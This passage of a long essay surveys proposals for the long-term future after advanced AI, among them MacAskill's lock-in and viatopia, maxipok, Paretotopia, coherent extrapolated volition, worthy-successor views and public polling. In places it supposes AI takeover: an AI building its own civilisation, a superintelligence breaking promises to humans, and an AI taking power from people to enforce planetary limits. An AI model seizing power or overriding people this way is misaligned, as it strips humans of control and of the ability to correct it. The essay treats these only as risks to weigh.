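A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. It could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The strategy works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly enough. If the risk were 10% in every period, the government would have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods. If the risk started at 10% and then halved each time, the government would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

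Sceptics expect the effects of present choices, other than extinction, to fade over time. Empires, religions and constitutions have always changed, and sceptics see no reason for this to stop. An AI that enforced a constitution would have to apply it to things its drafters never imagined, so its interpretation might gradually change. Restoring the original AI might not help much, since it would predate those things too, as James Madison predated the internet.

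MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in one slot. He also thinks extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there would still be about an even chance of aliens settling this part of the universe. Treating both chances as 50%, there is only a 25% chance that it would stay empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who used its resources, so people who think it valuable need some view about whether humans would use them better than their replacements would.

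The same is true of an AI takeover, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks this would make the far future worse already accepts that an event this century could have lasting and predictable effects other than extinction. They could still doubt that people can foresee the effects of smaller choices, such as the wording of a treaty. MacAskill makes a good case that the effects of some choices could last, but those of a mistaken attempt to improve the future could last just as long as those of a successful one.

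### Bostrom's rule and the argument against it

If later generations could correct everything except a catastrophe, people now could follow a simple rule that Bostrom proposed and called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a totalitarian world government that never ends.

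MacAskill and Guive Assadi, writing for Forethought, argue against this rule with an example. In their example, terrorists may soon have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If survival without this government is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

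MacAskill and Assadi divide a plan's effect into its effect on *P*, the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and its effect on *K*, the value of the future if people avoid catastrophe. The subscript *x* stands for the plan and *b* for doing nothing.

Change in expected value = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first part is the benefit of reducing the risk, here 0.01. The second is the change in how good a surviving future is, here −0.05. Someone following maxipok would count only the first part and so choose the world government, although its total effect is −0.04. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

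Maxipok would still be a good guide if the second part were nearly always small. Bostrom suggested that it might be, because many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually "asymptote to the optimal track", correcting what earlier generations had missed. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might never care about what is good, or might avoid hearing arguments about it. They also expect different groups to divide up space. If people who used their resources well got a tenth of the galaxies and everyone else wasted theirs, the future would be worth about 0.1. If they got half, it would be worth about 0.5. Increasing their share would therefore be valuable even though it prevented no catastrophe.

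Bostrom's rule has a practical advantage, because governments that disagree about almost everything else can agree that they don't want everyone to die. Agreeing on who should have the galaxies would be much harder.

In a reply that appears in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi refute a stricter rule than Bostrom's. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by whether people do better following it than following another rule. Cotton-Barratt also finds it plausible that most harmful kinds of lock-in would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These kinds of lock-in would then count as existential catastrophes, which anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent.

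This is a good defence of maxipok, but it makes the rule much more demanding. Permanent slavery for digital beings, or a careless division of space, could be an existential catastrophe even if every human were healthy, rich and content. People who followed the rule would have to look for such dangers now. They couldn't work only on today's problems and preventing extinction, and leave the rest to their descendants.

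## What kinds of long-term future do people propose?

To look for dangers such as a careless division of space, people need some idea of what a good future would be, and their proposals differ widely. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates proposals that describe a destination from those that describe only the conditions for finding one. Most of the proposals assume cured diseases, clean energy and plenty of wealth. They differ on who should decide what happens next, what should be permanent, and whether humans should stay in charge.

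### Sharing a much larger economy

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, calls his proposal Paretotopia, after Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. He introduced the idea in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and developed it in an article of the same name (2024). He thinks that if AI could make resources a thousand times as plentiful, and people understood this in advance, they would have much less reason to fight over their shares.

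His argument assumes that every doubling of someone's resources is worth the same to them. Suppose two countries start with half of everything each. The table gives each country's gain in doublings, and the last column shows how risky a grab for 90% could be and still pay, if a failed grab left the country where it started. (The figures are the author's calculation from Drexler's scenarios.)

| Growth in total resources | Gain from an equal share | Gain from taking 90% | Gain from being left with 10% | Grabbing pays if the risk of failure is below |
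|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.85 | −2.32 | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 | 8% |

Taking 90% instead of half always adds 0.85 doublings. But with thousandfold growth, a country that starts a fight risks losing nearly ten doublings to gain less than one.

Drexler says it is important that leaders in effect face a single decision about a huge expansion. If growth instead came 50% at a time, a thousandfold increase would take about 17 steps, and leaders who looked only one step ahead would see only a 50% gain each time. Some people also want things that growth can't supply. Drexler thinks great wealth would ease competition for status a little, but he admits that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

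The last row shows a more serious difficulty. A country left with 10% would still gain 7.64 doublings, so by the same reasoning it should give in unless it had at least a 77% chance of winning an equal share by fighting. A greedy country that knew this might expect little resistance. Drexler replies in part that plans people regard as fair are more likely to win support, and people do often refuse unfair offers even when refusing leaves them worse off. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect countries to protect the growth than to share it fairly.

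### Communities that people can leave

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people differ too much for any one society to be best for everyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he proposed a framework in which people could form whatever communities they liked and leave them when they wished. A monastery, a socialist commune and a city of gamblers could exist side by side, as long as none imposed its way of life on the others.

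Nozick supported this with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and fill it with people, but they can all leave for worlds of their own. If you made yourself a king who took everything, your subjects would leave. A world would last only if its inhabitants could not do better elsewhere. Communities would compete for members, and each person could expect to receive roughly what their presence was worth to the others.

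Advanced AI could undermine that last step. If machines did everything better than people, a newcomer might have little to offer any community, and the right to leave isn't much use to someone no community will accept. A guaranteed income or a piece of land would help, but someone would have to provide it.

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes two opposite ways the framework could fail. If people and ideas moved very easily between communities, a single culture might absorb all the others, perhaps helped by AI propaganda tailored to each listener. If communities closed their borders to prevent this, they could trap their members. A community might even design its members never to want to leave, so that they would still have the right to leave but it would be worthless. Nozick recognised a milder version of this problem in children, who do not choose where they are born,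 and he thought someone had to make sure they knew about the alternatives.

Someone also has to make communities let people leave, so the framework depends on at least one institution that is stronger than any community and that people cannot escape. Liberals have traditionally given this job to the state and restrained it with elections and courts. It is much less clear who could restrain an enforcer powerful enough to overrule a community run by superintelligence.

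### Markets with redistribution

Some people would rather adapt existing institutions. Simon, the reader who asked how protopians and viatopians would act differently, suggested in the same comment that governments should prevent any one company from monopolising superintelligence, tax activities that harm others, and let the future emerge from what people choose to buy and sell. He argued from the basic theorems of welfare economics that markets maximise social welfare if nothing interferes with their working.

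The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this is a common misunderstanding. The first theorem shows only that ideal markets reach an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Suppose AI makes the economy a thousand times larger and one man receives all the extra wealth. This is efficient, because giving a dollar to anyone else would leave him a dollar poorer, but billions of people would be as poor as before. The second theorem shows that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if governments first redistribute wealth in the right way. Ord pointed out that a fair outcome may then be due mostly to the redistribution rather than to the markets.

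Simon agreed that redistribution was essential. He still thought it was worth testing whether competition law, taxes and transfers would be enough, since societies already know something about all three.

The proposal depends above all on governments remaining able and willing to tax the owners of AI. Several plans for doing so already exist. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* mentions an OpenAI proposal for a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies, and a plan by Alex Bores, a congressional candidate, for an "AI dividend" to insure workers who lose their jobs. But a fund for Americans would not help most of the world's poor.

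Even a perfectly fair division of wealth among humans would leave out digital beings if they were property and could not own anything. They would depend on their owners' kindness, so this proposal needs another way to protect them.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of superintelligence, wanted to build an AI that would look beyond people's present wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he called the target humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He expected the text to go out of date within weeks, and later added that it had taken two days.

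In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without giving him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky's AI would apply this reasoning to everyone's wishes about everything. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together".

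The AI would then look for agreement among these predictions. *Mapping Positive Visions* explains that it would need strong agreement to take an action but less to refrain from one. Yudkowsky remarks in GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that if the predictions pointed in several directions, the AI should keep those possibilities open instead of choosing between them. If it found no agreement, it should visibly fail. As an additional safeguard, a "Last Judge" could veto the result.

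In a 2004 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose to change the process or replace the AI with something that was not AI, so the proposal is not a plan for permanent rule by AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he later thought his essay had confused the question of how the process should start with the question of whether the result would be "a Nice Place to Live".

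The proposal needs people's considered wishes to overlap enough to guide action, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A more immediate objection is that nobody could check the AI's work. The AI might announce that people would, after enough reflection, want something that nearly all of them now find repellent. If the judge vetoed every such surprise, humanity would never learn of its worst mistakes, but accepting them would leave it with no protection against the AI's mistakes.

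The designers would also have to decide whose volition counted before the AI could advise them. An AI that consulted only living humans might reach a different answer about farming from one that also consulted animals. In a decentralised version, everyone would have a personal AI that worked out their wishes and bargained with other people's AIs. This would give designers less power, but it could easily miss a wrong that nobody recognised, because each AI would be working for someone who shared the mistake.

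### Keeping humans in charge

Another group of proposals would leave these decisions to people and use AI to help them think. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes a future with AI tutors and other tools that extend people's abilities, but without AI systems that act on their own. Supporters believe making decisions is part of living well, so people would lose something even if a benevolent AI decided everything for them. They also think people learn what matters partly by making decisions. Aguirre's proposed limits on AI would help protect this kind of future.

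The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended a similar idea on The Trajectory, a podcast about AI. He hopes that humanity's successor will be a wiser civilisation, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly.

People would have to keep accepting some loss of speed, and perhaps of quality, while their competitors did not. They would also have to stop human control from becoming a formality. An official who has to review 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so she will probably approve nearly all of them, and a rival organisation could save money by doing without her. To avoid this, a society would have to limit how many decisions it handed to AI, as well as requiring a person to sign off on them.

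### Handing over to a successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, doesn't think humans should try to stay in charge for ever. He uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it decide the future. The description of *Joscha Bach*, The Trajectory's interview with the AI researcher, introduces a series on posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

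The best argument for this is that human minds are probably not the best that could exist. Suppose the resources that support one human could support a hundred digital minds with equally good lives. Someone who simply added up wellbeing would prefer the digital minds even if there were only a 2% chance that they felt anything, because the expected number of good lives would be 100 × 0.02 = 2, rather than one. People who hold person-affecting views reject this argument.

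But even someone who accepts it has little reason to replace humans. If people kept 1% of all resources and the digital minds got 99%, the total would fall by only about 1%. Successionists therefore also need to claim that humans would waste so much if they stayed in charge that they should give up control as well as resources. Humans might also be unable to take back control if their successor turned out to feel nothing, or to be clever but cruel.

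Faggella knows that his view is unpopular. At a symposium on worthy successors, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

Some people propose a bargain in which AI takes most of the universe and leaves humans enough to flourish. They need to explain why a superintelligence would keep its promise to people who could no longer threaten it. *Mapping Positive Visions* notes a further puzzle, since people who understood an AI well enough to verify such a promise could probably have built one that shared their values.

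Other people want to change humans instead of replacing them. The philosopher David Pearce wants to redesign the biology behind pain and depression, so that future minds would feel different degrees of bliss instead of pleasure and pain. Others hope to merge with AI until the difference between humans and AI no longer matters.

### A Catholic account

Most of these ideas come from a small circle of philosophers and technologists, but religious leaders have begun to describe what they want from AI too. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than another form of it. Pope Leo XIV followed it in May 2026 with his first encyclical, or formal letter to the Church, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), the encyclical rests on the conviction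 that human beings are always more than their achievements, their data profiles or any technical simulation of them, and that they find a full life in relationships and in giving themselves to others.

This is a standard for judging technology rather than a plan for society. By this standard, a world without disease or poverty could still fail if people spent their lives alone with machines that entertained them. The standard also addresses the fear that people will become useless, because it does not make anyone's worth depend on being useful or on doing anything better than a machine.

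Many secular people could accept that much. The account depends most on the belief that human beings have something no machine could have, and that belief is also where it could go most wrong. If a digital being did have feelings, someone already sure that it was a mere simulation might never look at the evidence.

### Enough for everyone

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), most of them economists and environmental researchers, object to the assumption that more is better. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth at people's expense.

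They would rather aim for the "Doughnut", a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. The hole in the middle represents people who lack essentials such as food, health care and education. The outer edge represents nine limits beyond which humanity damages the systems that keep the planet habitable, and it has already crossed seven of them. A good society stays in the ring between the hole and the outer edge. It has to meet every threshold but does not try to maximise anything.

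O'Neill and colleagues propose limits on the energy that data centres use, non-profit AI laboratories under collective ownership, and specialised tools in place of AI agents. Communities would decide democratically how much is enough. Governments would guarantee everyone a job, and AI would do the work that people dislike, though at present it may instead do the work they find satisfying. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs rated easiest to automate in 2013 estimates were the least satisfying, but that this relationship was weaker or even reversed in 2023 estimates.

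This account conflicts with Drexler's. If output grew a thousandfold while AI cut the materials needed for each product by 90%, total material use would still be 100 times what it is now. To keep total use at today's level, AI would have to cut the materials per product by 99.9%. Drexler's abundance would therefore require extraordinarily clean production or resources from beyond the Earth.

O'Neill and colleagues also doubt that present problems remain unsolved for lack of technology. They point out that renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels, and that the remaining obstacles to stopping climate change are political and economic. The same is largely true of malaria.

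Their proposal would only work if countries agreed on limits and kept to them even when a rival could gain by growing faster. A ceiling on computing set in 2030 could also delay a cure for ageing, and people who had enough by 2030 standards might never learn what they had missed. I also would not rely on the Doughnut to make superintelligence safe. An AI that had to keep everyone inside the ring for a thousand years might try to take power from people who could push humanity out of it.

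### Where the proposals differ

| Proposal | Who decides | What is meant to last | What becomes of humans | What it adds to solving present problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paretotopia | Existing powers, by agreement | Secure shares of new wealth | They live on, far richer | A reason to share instead of fight |
| Nozick's framework | Each community | The right to leave, and its enforcer | They live as their community chooses | Room for rival ideas of a good life |
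| Markets with redistribution | Buyers, sellers and governments | Very little | They live partly on transfers | A fairer division of wealth |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI, on the basis of people's predicted wishes | Nothing, if people would want to change it | Whatever they would want on reflection | A search for wrongs that nobody has noticed |
| Human agency | People, with AI tools | Limits on AI that acts by itself | They stay in charge | A say in what happens next |
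| Worthy successor | The successor | The transfer of power | They lose control and may disappear | Minds and experiences beyond human reach |
| Catholic teaching | People, under moral law | Human dignity | They remain human and responsible | Relationships and service to others |
| The Doughnut | Communities, democratically | Limits on the use of nature | Everyone has enough | Agreement about when to stop |

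People could combine several of these futures. For instance, some of Nozick's communities could live within the Doughnut while others grew rich in space, and they could trade with one another. But a society that handed power to a successor might lose the ability to try anything else.

*Mapping Positive Visions* suggests that the future people support often depends on what they fear most. Someone who worries that a terrorist will use AI to build a weapon may accept a very strong central authority, while someone who worries about a permanent dictatorship will want to spread power widely, even if that leaves some disorder. These two people could agree completely about what a good life is and still support different futures.

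Few of the proposals explain how to get from the present world to the future they describe. The order of events could matter a great deal. Drexler's proposal would require countries to make their agreement before one of them was strong enough to ignore it, and in Nozick's, members would need a right to leave their communities before any community could close its borders.

### What the public wants

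Pollsters rarely ask about the far future. They ask what people want from AI, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used a version of its Claude model to interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025. The users answered the question, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers by each person's main wish.

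| Main wish | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% |
| More free time | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Solving society's problems, such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Building a business | 8.7% |
| Learning | 8.4% |
| Creative work | 5.6% |

Fewer than one in ten interviewees mainly wanted to solve the kind of problem that AI companies promise to solve. Those who did talked most often about health, in many cases because they or a relative had been ill. Many people first asked for help with work, but when the interviewer asked what that would allow them to do, they talked about cooking with their mother or having time to read.

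In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 (Anthropic, 2026). The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, which 48% included, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36%. If everyone had chosen at random, each item would have got about 18%.

The two results are compatible. The interviewer asked what AI would do "for you", which invites personal answers, and counted only one wish per person. The survey asked about hopes in general and listed curing disease as an option, so people could choose it even if they might not have thought of it themselves. The samples also differed, since everyone in the first study already used Claude. Neither study asked people to describe a good society a century from now, so the lack of such descriptions doesn't show that people would be content if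 present problems were solved.

A few polls have covered stranger possibilities. *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes surveys of Americans that its author paid a commercial pollster to run from early 2025 onwards. The samples were small, at roughly 200 to 500 people per question, and the pollster's terms prevented the author from naming the company.

| Proposal | In favour | Opposed |
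|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health, with the option to change one's mind | 66% | 14% |
| Everyone works only as they like, and robots do the rest | 51% | 25% |
| The same freedom, but goods appear by magic | 38% | 34% |
| Everyone earns ten times as much | 39% | 19% |
| Better mental abilities for everyone | 42% | 19% |
| Colonising space | 37% | 16% |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% |

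Support for a life without necessary work fell by 13 points when magic replaced the robots, although the author had expected the new wording to raise it. Some people may have rejected the scenario because they didn't believe in it or because they value work. The question about living forever asked what respondents would choose for themselves, while the question about work asked whether the world would be better. People may want an option for themselves and still worry about what would happen if everyone had it.

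People's answers also change when a question states a trade-off. *AI Governance*, by the AI policy non-profit Fathom, explains that nearly everyone agrees with principles such as protecting children, so Fathom also asked people what they would give up for them. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 47% of the 2,036 respondents supported international cooperation on AI, but only 34% did when it would require the United States to give up some control. Drexler's agreement would probably require a similar concession.

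People come closest to describing a long-term future when they say what they don't want. Among the Claude users, 22% worried about losing human autonomy and 12% about losing meaning or creative work. In Anthropic's American survey, 56% worried that people would become unable to think for themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that the most popular reasons for developing advanced AI were solving major problems and creating abundance, while the most popular reasons against it were extinction, human weakness and the concentration of power.

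Americans also fairly consistently want humans involved in decisions. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read their medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human, 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that just 34% would let AI even assist with hiring decisions. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts.

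These answers support the human-agency proposals and count heavily against handing over to a successor. Yudkowsky could reply that people might think differently if they knew more, but a developer who acted on that reply would be overruling most of the public based on a prediction the public could not check.

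## Can a society prepare for a good future without knowing what it is?

Nobody can check an AI's prediction of what people would want after long thought, but people could do the thinking themselves. In the meantime, society would have to stay safe and free enough for them to act on their conclusions. MacAskill proposes a plan of this kind, which is to aim for viatopia (roughly, "by way of this place"), an intermediate state on track for a near-best future. Forethought's essay on viatopia compares this to a teenager getting a good education before choosing a career, and to adventurers lost in the wilderness who may not know where they should end up but know they could see more from higher ground.

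Both comparisons work because some steps help with many different goals. Doctors, engineers and novelists all need to read, so a child can usefully learn to read long before choosing a career. But a teenager can't keep every option open forever. Training as a surgeon probably means giving up the chance to be a dancer, and someone who never chooses may end up as neither.

### What MacAskill thinks a viatopia needs

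John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as health, intelligence, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would help a society whatever future its members aim for. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

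These goods would help a tyranny too. A dictator who hoped to rule for ever would be glad of better technology and would have every reason to avoid a nuclear war. MacAskill adds five conditions that should help a society steer towards good futures and away from bad ones:

- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
- People have the ability and motivation to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments and ideas win out over time in collective debates.
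- Decision-making helps people achieve what they value as fully as possible.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. In an interview recorded in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, he put more emphasis on four questions. How widely should society spread power? Who should have it, and should that include AI systems or future generations? Should people make the biggest decisions early or postpone them? And should they decide by voting, through markets or in some other way?

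### The precise definition

MacAskill's formal definition assigns extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 0.5, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. The values apply to a society's whole history, so someone who thinks a coup spoils everything good that follows can give a future containing one a lower value.

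Suppose a society has a 50% chance of a future worth 0.95, a 35% chance of one worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of extinction. The remaining 5% is the chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, worth −1. The society's expected value is

(0.5 × 0.95) + (0.35 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0) + (0.05 × −1) = 0.495

The society narrowly fails. If its worst futures were worth 0 instead of −1, it would score 0.545 and pass. To gain as much from its mediocre futures, it would have to shift about seven percentage points from them to near-best ones.

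| Chances | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of 0.95, 35% of 0.2, 10% of 0, 5% of −1 | 0.495 | No |
| 50% of 0.95, 35% of 0.2, 15% of 0 | 0.545 | Yes |
| A guarantee of 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 55% of 0.95, 45% of 0 | 0.523 | Yes |

The last two societies fit the definition, but neither seems to be on track for a near-best future. One is certain never to reach one, and the other has a 45% chance of extinction. MacAskill offers another definition for people who doubt that futures have numerical values. It requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. Neither society would meet this second definition, which seems closer to what he has in mind.

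Nobody could apply either definition with much confidence today. To know whether a society scores 0.5, people would have to know how good its possible futures are, which is the question viatopia was supposed to let them postpone. On an easygoing view, for instance, a society certain to reach common-sense utopia would already be a viatopia. MacAskill accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that if removing the obvious evils is nearly enough, viatopia "isn't that interesting", because society will probably get there anyway. In practice, people must rely on the list of conditions, so a lot depends on whether the list is right.

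### The long reflection

MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier promoted a more specific idea, the long reflection, a period safe from catastrophe in which humanity works out what it values before making irreversible choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed that humanity first achieve "existential security", meaning a very low risk of extinction and similar disasters. It would then reflect, and only afterwards try to fulfil its potential, for example by settling space.

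Early estimates of how long this would take were very high. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years. In one 2018 interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another that year he suggested a million years.

Ord clarified the idea in July 2026, after Dai (2026) criticised it in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He mainly wants philosophy, politics, religion and civil society to keep improving people's moral views in the very messy way they have over the last three thousand years, and he doesn't want a formal structure for this. He thinks it should ideally take thousands of years, and he has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future. He always imagined the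 reflection happening before superintelligence, with help from narrower and safer tools such as theorem provers.

Viatopia is a broader idea than the long reflection, which is one form it could take. Nozick's framework of communities that people can leave is another. A viatopia also need not last long. MacAskill suggests that superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might be over quickly. This differs greatly from Ord's version, because people who need superintelligence to help them reflect have to build it first, and building it is one of the most dangerous choices they would want to reflect on.

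Stefan Torges of Forethought doubts that AI could shorten the process to months without taking it over. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), he separates learning, or getting more accurate beliefs, from "becoming", or changing what one values. AI could speed up learning enormously. But suppose an AI tells a man that he would give up his desire for revenge if he became wiser. He would still want revenge until he went through the experiences that would change him, and Torges thinks this takes about as long as a human life. The man could tell the AI to act at once on his future self's wishes, but that would give power to someone whose values he doesn't share.

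This argument is persuasive for people who want to keep making their own decisions, though it supports a wait of decades better than a wait of 10,000 years. Torges acknowledges that it is weaker if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who understood them.

The length of the wait matters because a great many people could die during it. At the present rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, some 620 billion people would die in 10,000 years. Narrow tools might greatly extend lives long before then, so the number of deaths under Ord's version depends on how much such tools can do.

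### Would people judge a viatopia any better than a utopia?

In the forum discussion of Forethought's essay, a reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia would be better at describing a viatopia. If they are just as bad at it, he wrote, planning for one is either useless or harmful.

One answer is that a viatopia has to suit many possible futures, so people can get it roughly right without knowing the details of any of them. A well-meaning European reformer in 1800 might have described an ideal society in which wives obeyed their husbands and Europe ruled its colonies. But the same reformer, if asked what would help later generations do better, might have said peace, wealth, science and a free press, and most people today would still agree.

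But this reformer would probably have left women and colonised peoples out of the debates about how to use these things. People may be fairly good at listing useful resources but much worse at seeing who should have a say. MacAskill's question of whether AI systems should have power is a new version of that problem, and his list of conditions doesn't answer it.

Mathers also noticed that the list doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. MacAskill has since addressed at least the concentration of power. He told 80,000 Hours that he is "very pro distribution of power", whereas many people who worry about extinction want very few actors, or even one, to guide humanity through the most dangerous period. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflecting on them. The people who win total power are often cruel, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were, and a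 ruler with no equals hears few objections.

He grants that the opposite position is "not an insane view". If ten groups each had a weapon that could kill everyone, and each had an independent 1% chance of using it in any year, the total risk would be nearly 10% a year. Spreading power widely is much more attractive if society can prevent anyone from having such weapons.

### Would people agree on what good reflection is?

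Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, doubts two of MacAskill's conditions, that people should reflect on their values and that better arguments should win. In the same forum discussion, he pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI could make things worse. He also thinks people adopt moral views partly to gain status, and are reluctant to admit this because doing so would lower their status. In his opinion, society would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

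Dai later proposed a "Long Self-Correction" in place of the long reflection, because he thinks people need more than time to think. The human flaws he lists include having no workable moral theory, being overconfident about strategy and being easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. He has some hope because humans seem to have made progress on these flaws over very long periods, although he finds that progress mysterious.

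In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord agreed with so much of this that he considers the two proposals parts of the same thing. He and Dai still disagree about the order. Ord wants humanity to protect itself from catastrophe first and then reflect. He expects any traps in that reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people could steer the reflection towards a bad end or stop it too early.

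Ord's evidence comes from three thousand years in which no ruler could use a tireless, persuasive AI to talk to every citizen. His hope that traps will be slow is therefore much more believable if people hold back the most powerful AI, as he wants, than if they reflect with its help.

Other commenters disagreed about whether reflection has a right answer. One compared it to finding the prime factors of a huge number. Someone using the best available method could miss a factor, or a hypnotist could persuade them of a wrong one. Similarly, the conclusions people reach may differ from what they truly value. Another replied that a number has the same factors however anyone looks for them, while a person's values may depend on how they choose to reflect. If the second commenter is right, two groups could reflect carefully and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, and there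 would be no neutral way to tell whether the better arguments had won.

MacAskill partly answers Dai by relying more on trade between people with different values, since he is also unsure how far their views would converge. A viatopia would then depend more on fair bargaining than on people reaching the same conclusions. But some people would still have to reflect well, and he told 80,000 Hours that his biggest worry about relying on trade is blackmail.

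A comment on Dai's essay makes the more modest suggestion that society avoid pursuing any set of values too hard. Society could start with changes that hardly anyone considers wrong, such as ending poverty and reversing climate change. Doubts about reflection can therefore be a reason to work on present problems.

### Can a society lock in openness?

MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, but he also wants arrangements that nobody can easily overturn. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* asks what would keep a viatopia from drifting into lock-in, and who would decide when the reflection was finished. An institution strong enough to stop everyone else from making permanent choices would be hard to remove, and it could keep saying that people were not ready to make those choices.

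MacAskill says a society can lock in a method without locking in the results. He and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, discussed the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution. A few dozen men debated for nearly four months and agreed on a system that allowed free debate, experiments and amendments. Giving one family absolute power would also have locked in a system, but one with far less room for change.

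The convention also shows how a method can protect a wrong. The Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it forbade any amendment to that clause until then. Although that protection expired, slavery itself lasted until 1865, and it took a civil war to end it.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested viatopia "all the way down", in which society never settles on a final answer about how to live, so nobody has to declare the reflection over. But most people want to permanently rule out some options, such as torturing digital beings for fun. Someone has to decide which options to protect, which already requires views about what is good.

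The value of waiting depends on how well people would use the time. Suppose there are two plans for the future, one worth 1 and the other 0.1, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now gives an average of 0.55. If reflection would identify the better plan 80% of the time, waiting gives an average of 0.82, so waiting is better if the risk of losing everything in the meantime is below 33%. If Dai's doubts are justified and reflection would succeed only 60% of the time, waiting gives 0.64, and the risk must be below 14%.

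### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks trying to wait would itself be a disaster. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that small choices by many people often add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it forever.

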